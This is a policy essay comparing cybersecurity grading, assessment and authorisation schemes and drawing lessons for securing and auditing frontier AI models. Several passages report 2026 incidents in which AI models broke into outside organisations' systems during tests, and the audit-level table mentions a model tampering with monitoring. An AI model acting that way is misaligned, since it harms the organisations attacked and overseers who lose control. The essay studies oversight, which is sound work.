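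About a week before it applied the standard, Anthropic narrowed it. The earlier version had excluded only insiders working for a state. The new one also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who already have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The change is defensible, because a written exclusion is more honest than a promise the company can't keep. But it shows a problem opposite to the Orange Book's. A computer vendor could stay at C2 and sell its product as before, so the upper classes stayed nearly empty. An AI company whose model crosses a threshold has to meet the requirement, hold the model back or change the requirement, and changing it is the easiest option when the company wrote it.

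### Can anyone meet the top tier?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The obstacles included cost and missing technology. A developer would want hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights, and completely isolated networks for sensitive work. It would also have to vet its staff and suppliers against foreign intelligence services, which a private company can't do well alone.

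OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets out safeguards for "High" capability, but for "Critical" it commits the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. MLPS Level 5 also leaves its requirements unspecified, but there the state can step in with special arrangements. OpenAI would have to design the missing requirements itself while rivals continued to train their models. Leaving a tier blank is still better than filling it with measures guessed at years too early, provided that the company keeps its promise to stop.

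The Orange Book's history is a reason to write AI requirements in terms of attackers and results, and to keep the list of particular measures easy to revise. Requirements written this way would be open to dispute, because even "named objects" caused years of argument, and "stops a criminal syndicate" is vaguer. A regulator would therefore need to fix the attacker in the rule and publish a list of measures that it updates as methods change. NIST already revises its lists after public review. It made a minor update in August 2025, which FedRAMP plans to carry over into its own baselines without a second round of comment.

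### Who would pay for it?

Weak demand hurt the Orange Book because vendors had to recover the cost of security from buyers. An AI company buys security for its own servers, so it can adopt SL4 without customer demand, but it needs a reason to pay for more protection than its own losses would justify. Suppose better security would prevent a theft that has a 5 per cent chance of happening in a given year. If the theft would cost the company $200 million, the protection is worth $10 million a year to the company. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to other people, the protection is worth about $1 billion a year to society. Nobody knows the real figures, but a gap like this could easily exist for a dangerous model.

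Customers won't close that gap, because they can't see how well a company guards its weights and lose little if somebody steals them. Inconvenient security features meet resistance in AI too, though from different people. Strict weight security slows the company's researchers, who need the weights for daily experiments, and a company that falls behind its rivals may lose far more than it spends on security. Filters against misuse affect customers directly. A biologist whose ordinary questions are blocked may switch to a competitor, much as commercial buyers passed over mandatory controls.

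"C2 by '92" suggests that governments can create demand for a security level by requiring it, but should expect little above that level. A law requiring SL3 from every developer past a capability threshold would probably succeed, since large companies can install the necessary measures with existing technology, but it would not produce SL5. The early secure operating systems existed because the Pentagon and its research agency paid for much of the work, and the hardware and isolated networks for SL5 may need a similar sponsor.

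## Who assesses, who pays and who can refuse

A law requiring SL3 from every developer past a capability threshold would need somebody to check that developers had reached SL3, and somebody with the power to act if they hadn't. Graded cybersecurity schemes fill these roles in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What the assessor examines | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
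| MLPS | The operator, from a list of licensed firms | A whole system, against the requirements for its level | The police |
| Common Criteria | The vendor, from licensed laboratories in several countries | One product in a stated configuration | The national certifying authority |
| FedRAMP | The cloud provider, from accredited assessors | A cloud service, against its control baseline | The federal official who would authorise its use |
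| Inspectors general | The inspector general, with public money | An agency's security, through a sample of its systems | Nobody directly; the inspector reports to the agency's head and Congress |

In the first three arrangements, the organisation under examination picks the assessor and pays the bill.

### What a Level 3 assessment costs

Northern Laboratory, a licensed MLPS assessor in Shenyang, has applied to list on the Beijing Stock Exchange. The exchange questioned it about its prices and its use of outside firms, and the company's January 2026 reply gives figures for three and a half years.

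| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fee, Level 2 report (yuan) | 54,900 | 50,300 | 44,200 | 41,000 |
| Average fee, Level 3 report (yuan) | 62,600 | 57,800 | 55,700 | 44,900 |
| Assessment projects that used outside firms | 10.8% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 5.8% |

A Level 3 report now costs about $6,400, 28 per cent less than in 2022 and only 10 per cent more than a Level 2 report. The company attributes the fall to differences between projects and to better tools. The industry's price formula starts with the number of items to test, then adjusts for the number of servers, how many systems the client submits together and whether the assessor has tested them before.

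Its gross margin on testing stayed at around 70 per cent while fees fell. If Level 3 reports earn the average margin, the direct cost of producing one dropped from about 20,000 yuan to 13,000. That is roughly 63 yuan, or $9, for each of the 211 general requirements at that level. Automation could explain a figure this low, since a program can read many security settings in seconds, but so could less thorough testing.

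Most of the company's clients are government bodies and state firms, which buy by tender and score bidders on technical quality as well as price. In 2024 the company won a contract to assess Shenyang's government systems for 3.48 million yuan, although three rivals had bid less. But a technical score rewards qualifications and experience, so it gives an assessor no reason to report more faults than the client wants to hear about.

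The exchange also asked whether the company was secretly subcontracting assessments. Chinese rules forbid this, and in serious cases the authorities can suspend a firm's assessment work until it fixes the problem. Northern Laboratory replied that outside firms did only auxiliary work, such as listing a client's equipment, mapping its network and preparing forms, while its own certified staff did the testing. The company's lawyers agreed, competitors do the same, and no regulator has penalised it. However, most of the outside firms have no MLPS licence, and the industry has no settled definition of auxiliary work.

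Auxiliary work made up most of some projects. For a 2023 assessment commissioned by the police bureau of Shenfu, a development zone in Liaoning, an unlicensed contractor accounted for 66 per cent of the direct cost. Even listing equipment can affect the assessment, because nobody will test a server that is missing from the list. Some contractors also helped clients grade and file their systems, so the firm that checks whether a system meets its level may have helped choose that level.

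### When the vendor chooses the laboratory

The US government arranged and paid for Orange Book evaluations because its own departments would rely on the products. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) argues that this arrangement gave the evaluators sound incentives but made them slow. An evaluation could take two or three years, by which time the product was out of date.

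European governments instead licensed commercial laboratories and let the vendor arrange the evaluation. Anderson calls this a "pernicious innovation", because vendors began looking for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. The Common Criteria adopted the European model for all but the highest levels of evaluation, and participating countries are supposed to recognise one another's certificates. By Anderson's account, German evaluations were almost impossibly difficult and cost perhaps three times as much as Hungarian ones, while Hungary and Spain let their laboratories treat clients leniently. Nobody fixed this because officials couldn't discuss it in public without offending another government.

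Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence for poor work. A laboratory has less reason to be strict if that penalty is unlikely. Suppose a strict report has a 20 per cent chance of driving away a client worth $1 million, an expected loss of $200,000, and losing its licence would cost the laboratory $10 million. Leniency is then more profitable if it carries less than a 2 per cent chance of losing the licence, which is always the case when authorities never withdraw licences.

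Authorities have their own reasons not to challenge an evaluation. In the late 1990s France wanted a European standard for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. British and German officials thought the French proposal insecure. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, recount how the French wrote a protection profile (a document that sets out what a type of product must defend against) to suit their own industry, then had an English laboratory evaluate it. Challenging the result would have meant challenging the credibility of Britain's own laboratories, and the British government let the proposal through.

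Vendors can also bias an evaluation before it starts, since anyone may propose a protection profile. One profile for cash machines "elected not to include any security policy". Vendors can also push for stricter requirements. Smartcard makers pressed laboratories to require that rival devices be developed on networks cut off from the internet, which raised competitors' costs. A large AI developer might likewise support an expensive audit standard because smaller firms couldn't afford to meet it.

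Organisations can also use a scheme's name to promote products that were never certified. British banks described their card terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated", which was true because a licensed laboratory had examined them. But nobody had filed the report with GCHQ, the British authority, and the banks' trade association kept the results and the laboratory's name secret. When researchers easily broke into the terminals, GCHQ disclaimed responsibility because the devices had never been certified.

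Anderson's evidence consists of cases and complaints from the industry. A fairer test would send the same product to several laboratories, but he cites no such test. His history also includes a partial counterexample, Underwriters' Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical and fire equipment. It earns much of its income from testing fees, yet Anderson considers its incentives reasonably sound because insurers pay for many of the fires and burglaries that follow a bad test. German insurance laboratories have also withdrawn certificates as methods of attack improved. Having vendors pay for testing therefore seems to do the most damage when none of a laboratory's backers has to pay for its mistakes. AI evaluators are in that position for now, as some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI at all.

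### A buyer who can say no

A cloud provider that wants federal customers hires and pays its own FedRAMP assessor, so the assessor has a reason to be lenient. The safeguard is the federal official who reads the report. The official's agency will put its own data on the service and suffer if it is insecure, so the official has more reason to read the report carefully than a distant certifying body would.

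The official also wants the service, and saying no takes time and staff. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reports that FedRAMP couldn't keep up with the number of providers applying, and that some agencies responded by using services that had no authorisation. The delays therefore weakened security as well as being inconvenient, because they pushed agencies towards services that nobody had checked.

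Inspectors general can assess a department without relying on its good will. Each works inside a federal department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head, who in most departments can't stop an audit. FISMA requires a yearly independent evaluation of every agency's security, and the inspector general either does this or hires an outside auditor. The president can dismiss an inspector general, which limits their independence.

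Audits by inspectors general show what an assessor without a paying client can find. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors that had vouched for their own compliance, and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor login. The inspector general couldn't cancel a contract, but the department later changed its rules so that many contractors need an outside assessment to stay eligible for contracts. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's own audits of medical providers were too narrow to judge how well they protected patient records.

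### RAND's comparison of American regimes

FedRAMP is one of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied to find lessons for AI. They say they studied seven cases but list eight: chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, contractors with sensitive defence data, cloud services, health records and payment cards. Between January and March 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI laboratories. Some federal experts were reluctant to talk while a new administration was settling in.

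The study identifies four elements that a regime needs. Each has failed somewhere.

| Element | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | The health department fell to 60 investigators at one point, for more than a million organisations |
| Security requirements | Officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for over a decade |
| Compliance verification | Some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses got payment card certificates |
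| Enforcement | Some power companies ignored the grid's voluntary standards until Congress added penalties in 2005 |

Mitch and colleagues then sketch four models for AI developers and rate each one.

| Model | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards for high-risk developers | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Suspending the developer's operations | High | High | High |
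| Authorisation for federal use | Outside assessors | Withdrawing the authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors, then an industry committee | Withdrawing the certificate and saying so in public | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody routinely | None | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. The researchers say they couldn't establish which kind of regime protects best. They think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but an industry scheme may be enough if the risks are modest.

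The "Medium" ratings understate a weakness of the second model. A developer that finds the requirements too strict can give up federal customers and keep selling to everyone else. The government would then have to relax its standards or lose oversight of the developer. As with C2, federal purchasing would probably persuade developers to adopt only the requirements that are cheap to meet.

### Grading the audit itself

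*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They measure how much confidence an audit of a company deserves, not how good its safeguards are, so a thorough AAL-3 audit could conclude that the safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length and access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus limited documents | Differences between documents and practice; hidden training runs | $300,000 to $600,000 |
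| AAL-2 | Months; some access to internals, training logs, staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

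Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have both expertise and a stake in more auditing.

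They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a true finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A company might protect its public model well but run a version with fewer safeguards internally, or secure its customer service but not the servers that store the weights. This is the system boundary problem again, because an AI company at AAL-1 largely decides which models the auditor hears about, just as Northern Laboratory's contractors list the equipment for an assessor to test.

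The payment rules seem to be in the wrong order. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. At AAL-1 and AAL-2 the company may pay, although AAL-2 adds safeguards such as disclosed contract terms, limits on an auditor's dependence on one client, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. If Anderson is right, independent payment matters most in a short audit that takes the company's statements on trust, because the auditor has the most room to be lenient there. Independent payment would also be easier to introduce now than the monitoring that AAL-3 needs. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay, and for a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, but the Common Criteria authorities had a similar power over laboratories and didn't use it.

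An audit's cost is small compared with a large developer's revenue. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. A regulator could collect that sum from every large developer, choose the auditors itself and have them report to it directly.

### The European Commission's power to refuse

The Commission has the clearest legal authority over frontier models. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

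The first test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the Commission's AI Office first looked at documents the companies had volunteered. It judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information on matters including security and outside evaluation.

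On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had sent only these requests and was still assessing the replies. It had reached this stage about five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers them, the Commission can refuse a finished product but can do little about a model still in the laboratory, when its developer knows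 least about it.

### An American refusal without published rules

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Just Security noted that the order creates no mandatory licence and argued that a president couldn't lawfully create one without authority from Congress.

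The government soon used export controls as another way to refuse. A Commerce Department order of 12 June took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline until 1 July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the later limit on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. The result is licensing in practice, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

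The episode's one merit was speed. The Commerce Department stopped two models immediately, while the Commission needed months to ask questions. If the models had been as dangerous as officials feared, a five-month inquiry would have been useless.

But a developer can't prepare for a test whose criteria are secret. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that it was still withholding the details. *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios) describes interventions in individual companies without clear rules. A cloud provider that FedRAMP turns down can read the baseline and see which controls it lacks, but neither Anthropic nor anyone judging the officials' decision had a published standard to measure Fable 5 against.

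Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out other motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which in effect barred defence contractors from using its technology. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June action continued this feud. The timing supports that suspicion only circumstantially, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a more general worry about powerful models.

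The James Madison Institute points out that when a government stands between a company and its revenue, it can ask for concessions that have nothing to do with safety. This holds whatever the motive was. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", though OpenAI went along with it. A company in that position has little choice, and the public may never learn what it conceded.

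### Independence and expertise

The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that built it, and few outsiders have the skill, computing power and access to test one properly. A regulator that insisted on complete independence might end up with assessors who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Anderson describes a similar problem at the US Food and Drug Administration, which allowed about half a day of engineering effort for each medical device and worked only from the manufacturer's documents.

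Relying on the developer's experts has had worse results. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's engineers take over much of the safety certification it had once done itself. By Anderson's account, it had come to see its job as supporting the company, which was by then the only American maker of large airliners. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Afterwards, the agency went back to checking each plane itself as it left the factory.

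Government institutes may be able to combine expertise with financial independence. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers fixed them. The institutes had skilled staff and access to the models, and didn't need the developers' fees. They still needed the developers' cooperation, because voluntary testing lasts only as long as a company finds it useful. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but it would also give more leverage to a government that might misuse it.

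Separating testing from the decision to block a release could limit the misuse. A technical body could test the model and publish its findings, with dangerous details removed. A separate authority could then decide whether to block the release, using written criteria and giving reasons that the company could challenge in court. Officials could still act for the wrong reasons, but they would have to explain a refusal that the test results didn't support. In an emergency, the authority could be allowed to block a model at once, but the order would expire after a few weeks unless the authority published its case.

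Oversight also works better when more than one government can refuse approval. After the second 737 Max crash, regulators in other countries began grounding the aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration could no longer protect Boeing. The European Commission could act as a similar check on an American model that the US government had approved too easily. It would first need testers who can reach their own conclusions, because a second authority that relies on the first one's assessment adds very little.

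## Authorisation, expiry and re-grading

An authorisation to operate, a senior official's signed decision to let a US federal computer system run, normally has an end date. The date is meant to make someone look again at a system that may have changed since the last assessment. At two large agencies, systems often kept running after the date had passed.

### What the official signs

The official receives a plan describing the system and its safeguards, the assessor's findings, and a list of unfixed weaknesses with target dates for fixing them. Most systems have some unfixed weaknesses, so the official must decide whether the agency can accept the risk they pose. The signed decision may set conditions, such as fixing a particular flaw within 90 days.

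The State Department inspector general's *Management Assistance Report* (2017) describes the signature on an authorisation as explicit acceptance of the risk to the department and to "individuals, other organizations, and the nation". The chief information officer signs for the department's systems, chooses the expiry date and takes responsibility for their security. People whose passport records are on a system bear part of the risk but have no say in accepting it.

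An authorisation at the State Department lasts at most three years, the usual federal term. The official must also sign again whenever a change could affect the system's risk. Staff normally start the renewal four to six months before the authorisation expires. If it expires without a new signature, the system no longer has permission to run, and on a strict reading the department should turn it off.

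NIST's 2018 framework also allows an authorisation with no end date, called ongoing authorisation, if monitoring gives the official up-to-date information about the risk.

### Systems that outlived their authorisations

In May 2017 the department's official inventory listed 396 systems that it had to report under FISMA. Of these, 212 had expired authorisations and another 91 had no expiry date on record. Only 93, or 23 per cent, had authorisations that were clearly up to date.

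The inspectors were checking five systems for something else when they found that four had lapsed authorisations. One of the four tracked employees' security clearances and another held passport records. The Consular Consolidated Database, which gathers data from consular posts around the world, had no authorisation from 31 March 2016 until July 2017.

The department also didn't know how many systems it had. Its inventory listed 396, its security office's spreadsheet listed 413 and the chief information officer's quarterly report listed 549. An official explained that the quarterly figures came from the spreadsheet and that the numbers changed over time. But 136 systems in the quarterly report were missing from the spreadsheet, and an expiry date has no effect on a system that isn't listed.

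The State Department's Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation after confirming that the passport system's authorisation had been extended to July 2019. An extension makes a system compliant again, but it isn't evidence that anyone has retested the safeguards.

Six years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the department again. The GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity, Jennifer Franks, told Federal News Network that only 44 per cent of 494 systems had an authorisation. This may not have been an improvement, because the share in 2017 was already 46 per cent if all 91 undated systems were valid.

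GAO's *Cybersecurity* blames the department's structure for many of its security problems. Its bureaus buy much of their own equipment and run many of their own systems, so the official who accepts the risk can't see all of it. In February 2024 the department told GAO that it had significantly reduced the backlog, but it had not yet given GAO evidence of this.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, had a similar backlog before one of the most damaging breaches in the government's history. OPM's inspector general reported in a November 2014 FISMA audit that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without valid authorisation. Two of the 11 were shared networks that hosted about two-thirds of the agency's systems, so the problem extended well beyond those 11. The inspector general recommended that OPM's director consider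 shutting down the unauthorised systems.

The US Office of Personnel Management kept systems running after their authorisations had expired. In April 2015 its chief information officer extended every authorisation that had expired or would expire before October 2016. That spring the agency discovered that intruders had stolen the personnel records of 4.2 million people, and later found that they had also taken background investigation records on 21.5 million.

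The intruders got in with a contractor's stolen login, not because the authorisations had lapsed. The 2014 audit had already warned that none of OPM's 47 major systems required staff to log in with a smart card. Renewing the authorisations on time would have brought this weakness to an official's attention, but the official might have accepted it anyway.

### Why officials rarely switch a system off

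The State Department knew what turning off the consular database would do, because a hardware failure in June 2015 had disrupted visa processing around the world for about two weeks. An official who shut the database down on purpose would get the blame the same day, while the harm from leaving it on is uncertain and may come years later, under a different official.

Keeping a system on after its authorisation expires may be the right decision. Suppose a shutdown costs $2 million a day and renewal takes six months. Keeping the system off until renewal would cost about $360 million. If the lapse adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $1 billion breach, running without authorisation for those six months adds an expected loss of $25 million. The system's operators can do the same sum, so they know that nobody will carry out the threat to shut it down, and the deadline gives them little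 reason to hurry.

Officials can find it hard to refuse even a first approval. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that in 2024 federal reviewers of a large Microsoft cloud product complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive information moving between servers. The reviewers couldn't vouch for the product's security, but FedRAMP approved it anyway. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, called this "security theater".

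Milder penalties are easier to use. An official can disconnect a system from other networks, stop it from taking new users or publish its problems. In July 2026 FedRAMP added the status "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)" to its public list of cloud services, along with a flag for services under a corrective action plan and a log of each service's certification history. Customers can now see that a service has problems before anyone decides whether to remove it.

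### From paperwork to continuous monitoring

Renewals are also expensive. John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on authorisation paperwork for about 150 major systems. The paperwork filled 95,000 pages, and much of it described systems that had since changed.

Streufert's alternative was a program called iPost, which scanned the department's computers every few days and gave each one points for its weaknesses. A known software flaw scored

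points = 0.01 × severity³

where severity runs from 0 to 10. The worst possible flaw scored 10 points, as much as 125 flaws of severity 2, so staff couldn't get a good score by fixing trivial problems and leaving a serious one. Every embassy and office received a letter grade based on its average score per computer. Streufert reported that the total fell by nearly 90 per cent in the first year.

The fall shows that staff fixed what the programme counted, but it is weaker evidence about the State Department's overall security. In 2011 GAO found that the scoring covered only Windows machines on the main unclassified network, and that the department couldn't show how far its scores reflected the threats it faced. The experiment also didn't lead to a lasting department-wide system. In its later review GAO found that the department had yet to fully implement its continuous monitoring programme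 or set minimum frequencies for checking its safeguards. The department was still using more than 23,000 pieces of hardware that their makers no longer supported.

FedRAMP is now moving cloud services in the same direction. Its new route, 20x, relies on evidence that software can collect and check repeatedly, rather than the long documents used in the older route, Rev5. FedRAMP finished its pilots and made 20x available first for Class A (pilot), Class B (low) and Class C (moderate). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set 3 August 2026 as the opening date for Class A applications and 31 August for the other two.

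FedRAMP scheduled a pilot for high-level services between October 2026 and March 2027, so the services that could do the most harm will be the last to change over. FedRAMP will stop granting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its own version of NIST's framework. The Pentagon criticised the old process for relying on static checklists and manual work. The Construct follows a system through five phases, from design to operations, and calls for automated monitoring that keeps an authorisation up to date. The announcement gave mostly principles rather than procedures, so programme managers needed further instructions before they could stop using the old paperwork.

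Continuous monitoring only works for things a machine can measure. A scanner can find a missing software update within hours, but it can't detect that an office has started keeping medical records on a system graded for staff rotas. The system then needs re-grading, because the harm a failure would cause has changed even though every safeguard still works.

### China's refiling of 2025

Chinese operators used to file mainly when they first graded a system. Older filing rules, reproduced by the National Radio and Television Administration, gave them 30 days after settling on a level to take their forms to the police. On 8 March 2025 the Ministry of Public Security sent a letter requiring all operators of systems at Level 2 or above to update their filings by 30 November. A second letter, dated 27 April, answered 24 questions about the first, including how long a filing certificate stays valid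 and how often Level 5 systems need an assessment.

An operator's filing must now include a questionnaire on what data a system holds and whether any of it leaves the country, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). At Level 3 and above, operators must also send the police and their sector's regulator a yearly protection plan that lists their equipment, the faults they intend to fix and their future security work. The first plans were due by 30 June 2025.

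The questionnaire addresses the problem that scanners miss, because new kinds of data often make a level outdated. But a national refiling happens once, and levels can start going out of date again the next day. The yearly plans may reveal some of these outdated levels, if the police consider the level when they read them.

The ministry also changed how assessors report their results. According to *网络安全 2026*, a yearly review by the Chinese security company 绿盟, the ministry replaced the score out of 100 with three verdicts: compliant, basically compliant and non-compliant. A new appendix to the assessment report lists major hazards and what the operator has done about them. Yin and colleagues write that a system must still score over 90 per cent and have no major risks to count as compliant. The two accounts are consistent if assessors still calculate a percentage but no longer use it as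 the verdict.

Suppose a Level 3 system meets 205 of its 211 general requirements, but one of the six failures leaves a patient database open to the internet without a password. The system scores 97 per cent on a simple count, but under the new rule it can't be compliant until the operator secures the database. One serious fault is enough for an intruder, so the rule applies the logic of the high-water mark to assessment.

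A tender from a Shanghai district shows the letters in use. 上海市青浦区政务服务中心's *2026年青浦区重要网络和信息系统等级保护测评服务项目* (2026) asks for assessments of 72 systems, 49 at Level 3 and 23 at Level 2, with reports on the 2025 template. The Shanghai police require assessors to spend at least 200 hours on site for a Level 3 system and 100 for a Level 2 system, which makes it harder to cut prices by testing less. The assessors had to finish by 15 November. 绿盟 sees the new template as part of a move towards "dynamic protection", but a yearly assessment still records a system's state only at the time of the visit.

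Separate Chinese rules for data, which took effect on 20 August 2026, have a more flexible trigger for reassessment. CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that organisations handling "important data" must assess their risks every year. GMT8 Press adds that after a significant change that may harm security, they must promptly assess the part that changed and its effects, rather than repeat the whole assessment.

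### How often to re-grade an AI model

A developer that released four AI models in seven weeks would, at that pace, release about 30 in a year and 90 in the three years that a federal authorisation can last. The State Department allows four to six months for a renewal, which is longer than the seven weeks in which all four models would be released.

A three-year cycle is also too slow for the servers that hold the weights, but they are simpler to monitor. Software can check them for missing updates, new accounts and unusual data transfers, as it does on any other network. No comparable software can measure how dangerous a model is. A developer can run automatic tests on every version, but a full assessment needs people to spend weeks trying to draw out dangerous abilities.

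Current rules and frameworks therefore rely mostly on events, with a calendar in reserve.

| Rule or framework | What triggers a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | A fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model for release; a large jump in ability in an agent, even one used only internally; a major change in how people can use an existing model |
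| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A new model; further training, new tools or more computation per answer, if they undermine the last assessment; serious incidents; six months, for a company's most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model; for large developers, a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months |

The European code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has the most complete list of triggers for re-grading. It includes changes that leave a model's weights the same, because a tool for running programs or more time to reason can make the model more dangerous by letting it succeed at tasks it used to fail. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers have to judge for themselves whether an update needs a new report.

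Small changes can add up without setting off any of these triggers. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts, each update raises that rate by 15 per cent of its previous value, and the developer re-tests only when the rate has doubled. The developer will never re-test if it compares each version only with the one before, but comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed will trigger a new assessment at the fifth update, because 1.15⁵ is just over 2. Anthropic's six-month rule limits this drift, but a company can make many updates in six months.

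A price cut can matter as much as new training. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 200 attempts, and an attacker who can recognise success has $1,000 to spend. Cutting the price from $10 to $2 an attempt raises the attacker's chance of at least one success from 39 to 92 per cent. None of the four documents lists a lower price as a trigger, although OpenAI could treat a large cut as a change in how people can use the model.

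Other companies also modify models after their release. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could add almost 10²⁵ without reaching that limit, nearly enough to train a separate model at the systemic-risk threshold. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute, so compute is a poor trigger for these duties, just as it is a poor measure of danger.

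Internal use is the largest gap. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 did so during tests, so an assessment due at release would have come too late. OpenAI's framework covers an internal agent only if it is a large advance. Under SB 53, the developer must submit a summary of any risk assessment it has made, but the state has no chance to object before the model is used. It would be better to require an assessment when a company first gives a new model access to the internet, to its own code or to tools that act without approval. The company knows when that happens, and it can still withdraw the access.

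An expired AI authorisation would create the same dilemma as the consular database if the only penalty were to withdraw a model that millions of people use. A regulator could instead set out a series of steps in advance. For example, the developer might have to stop adding customers and tools when the authorisation expires, turn off the riskiest functions a month later, and withdraw the model only if it still had no new assessment. OPM's chief information officer could extend the agency's own expired authorisations with a memo, so the power to extend an AI authorisation should belong to someone outside the company. None of this would work for a model whose weights are public, so the assessment before release is the last one that can change who has access to it.

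## How operators get a lower level or a better score

An agency that extends an expired authorisation with a memo improves its records but not its security. Operators can get a similar result earlier in the process by grading a system too low, leaving its weak parts outside the boundary, scoring themselves generously or hiring a lenient assessor. The remedy depends on whether they do so on purpose. A fine may deter a company from lying about its safeguards, but it won't help an agency that has more systems than its staff can grade.

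### Systems graded late or not at all

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US government, had a backlog of that kind. In *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019), the TVA Office of the Inspector General counted 140 items that should have had a FIPS 199 grade but didn't: 75 websites, 19 systems connected with private information and 46 subcomponents of larger systems. The auditors thought TVA had designed the process well and that its security staff understood it, and they did not allege evasion.

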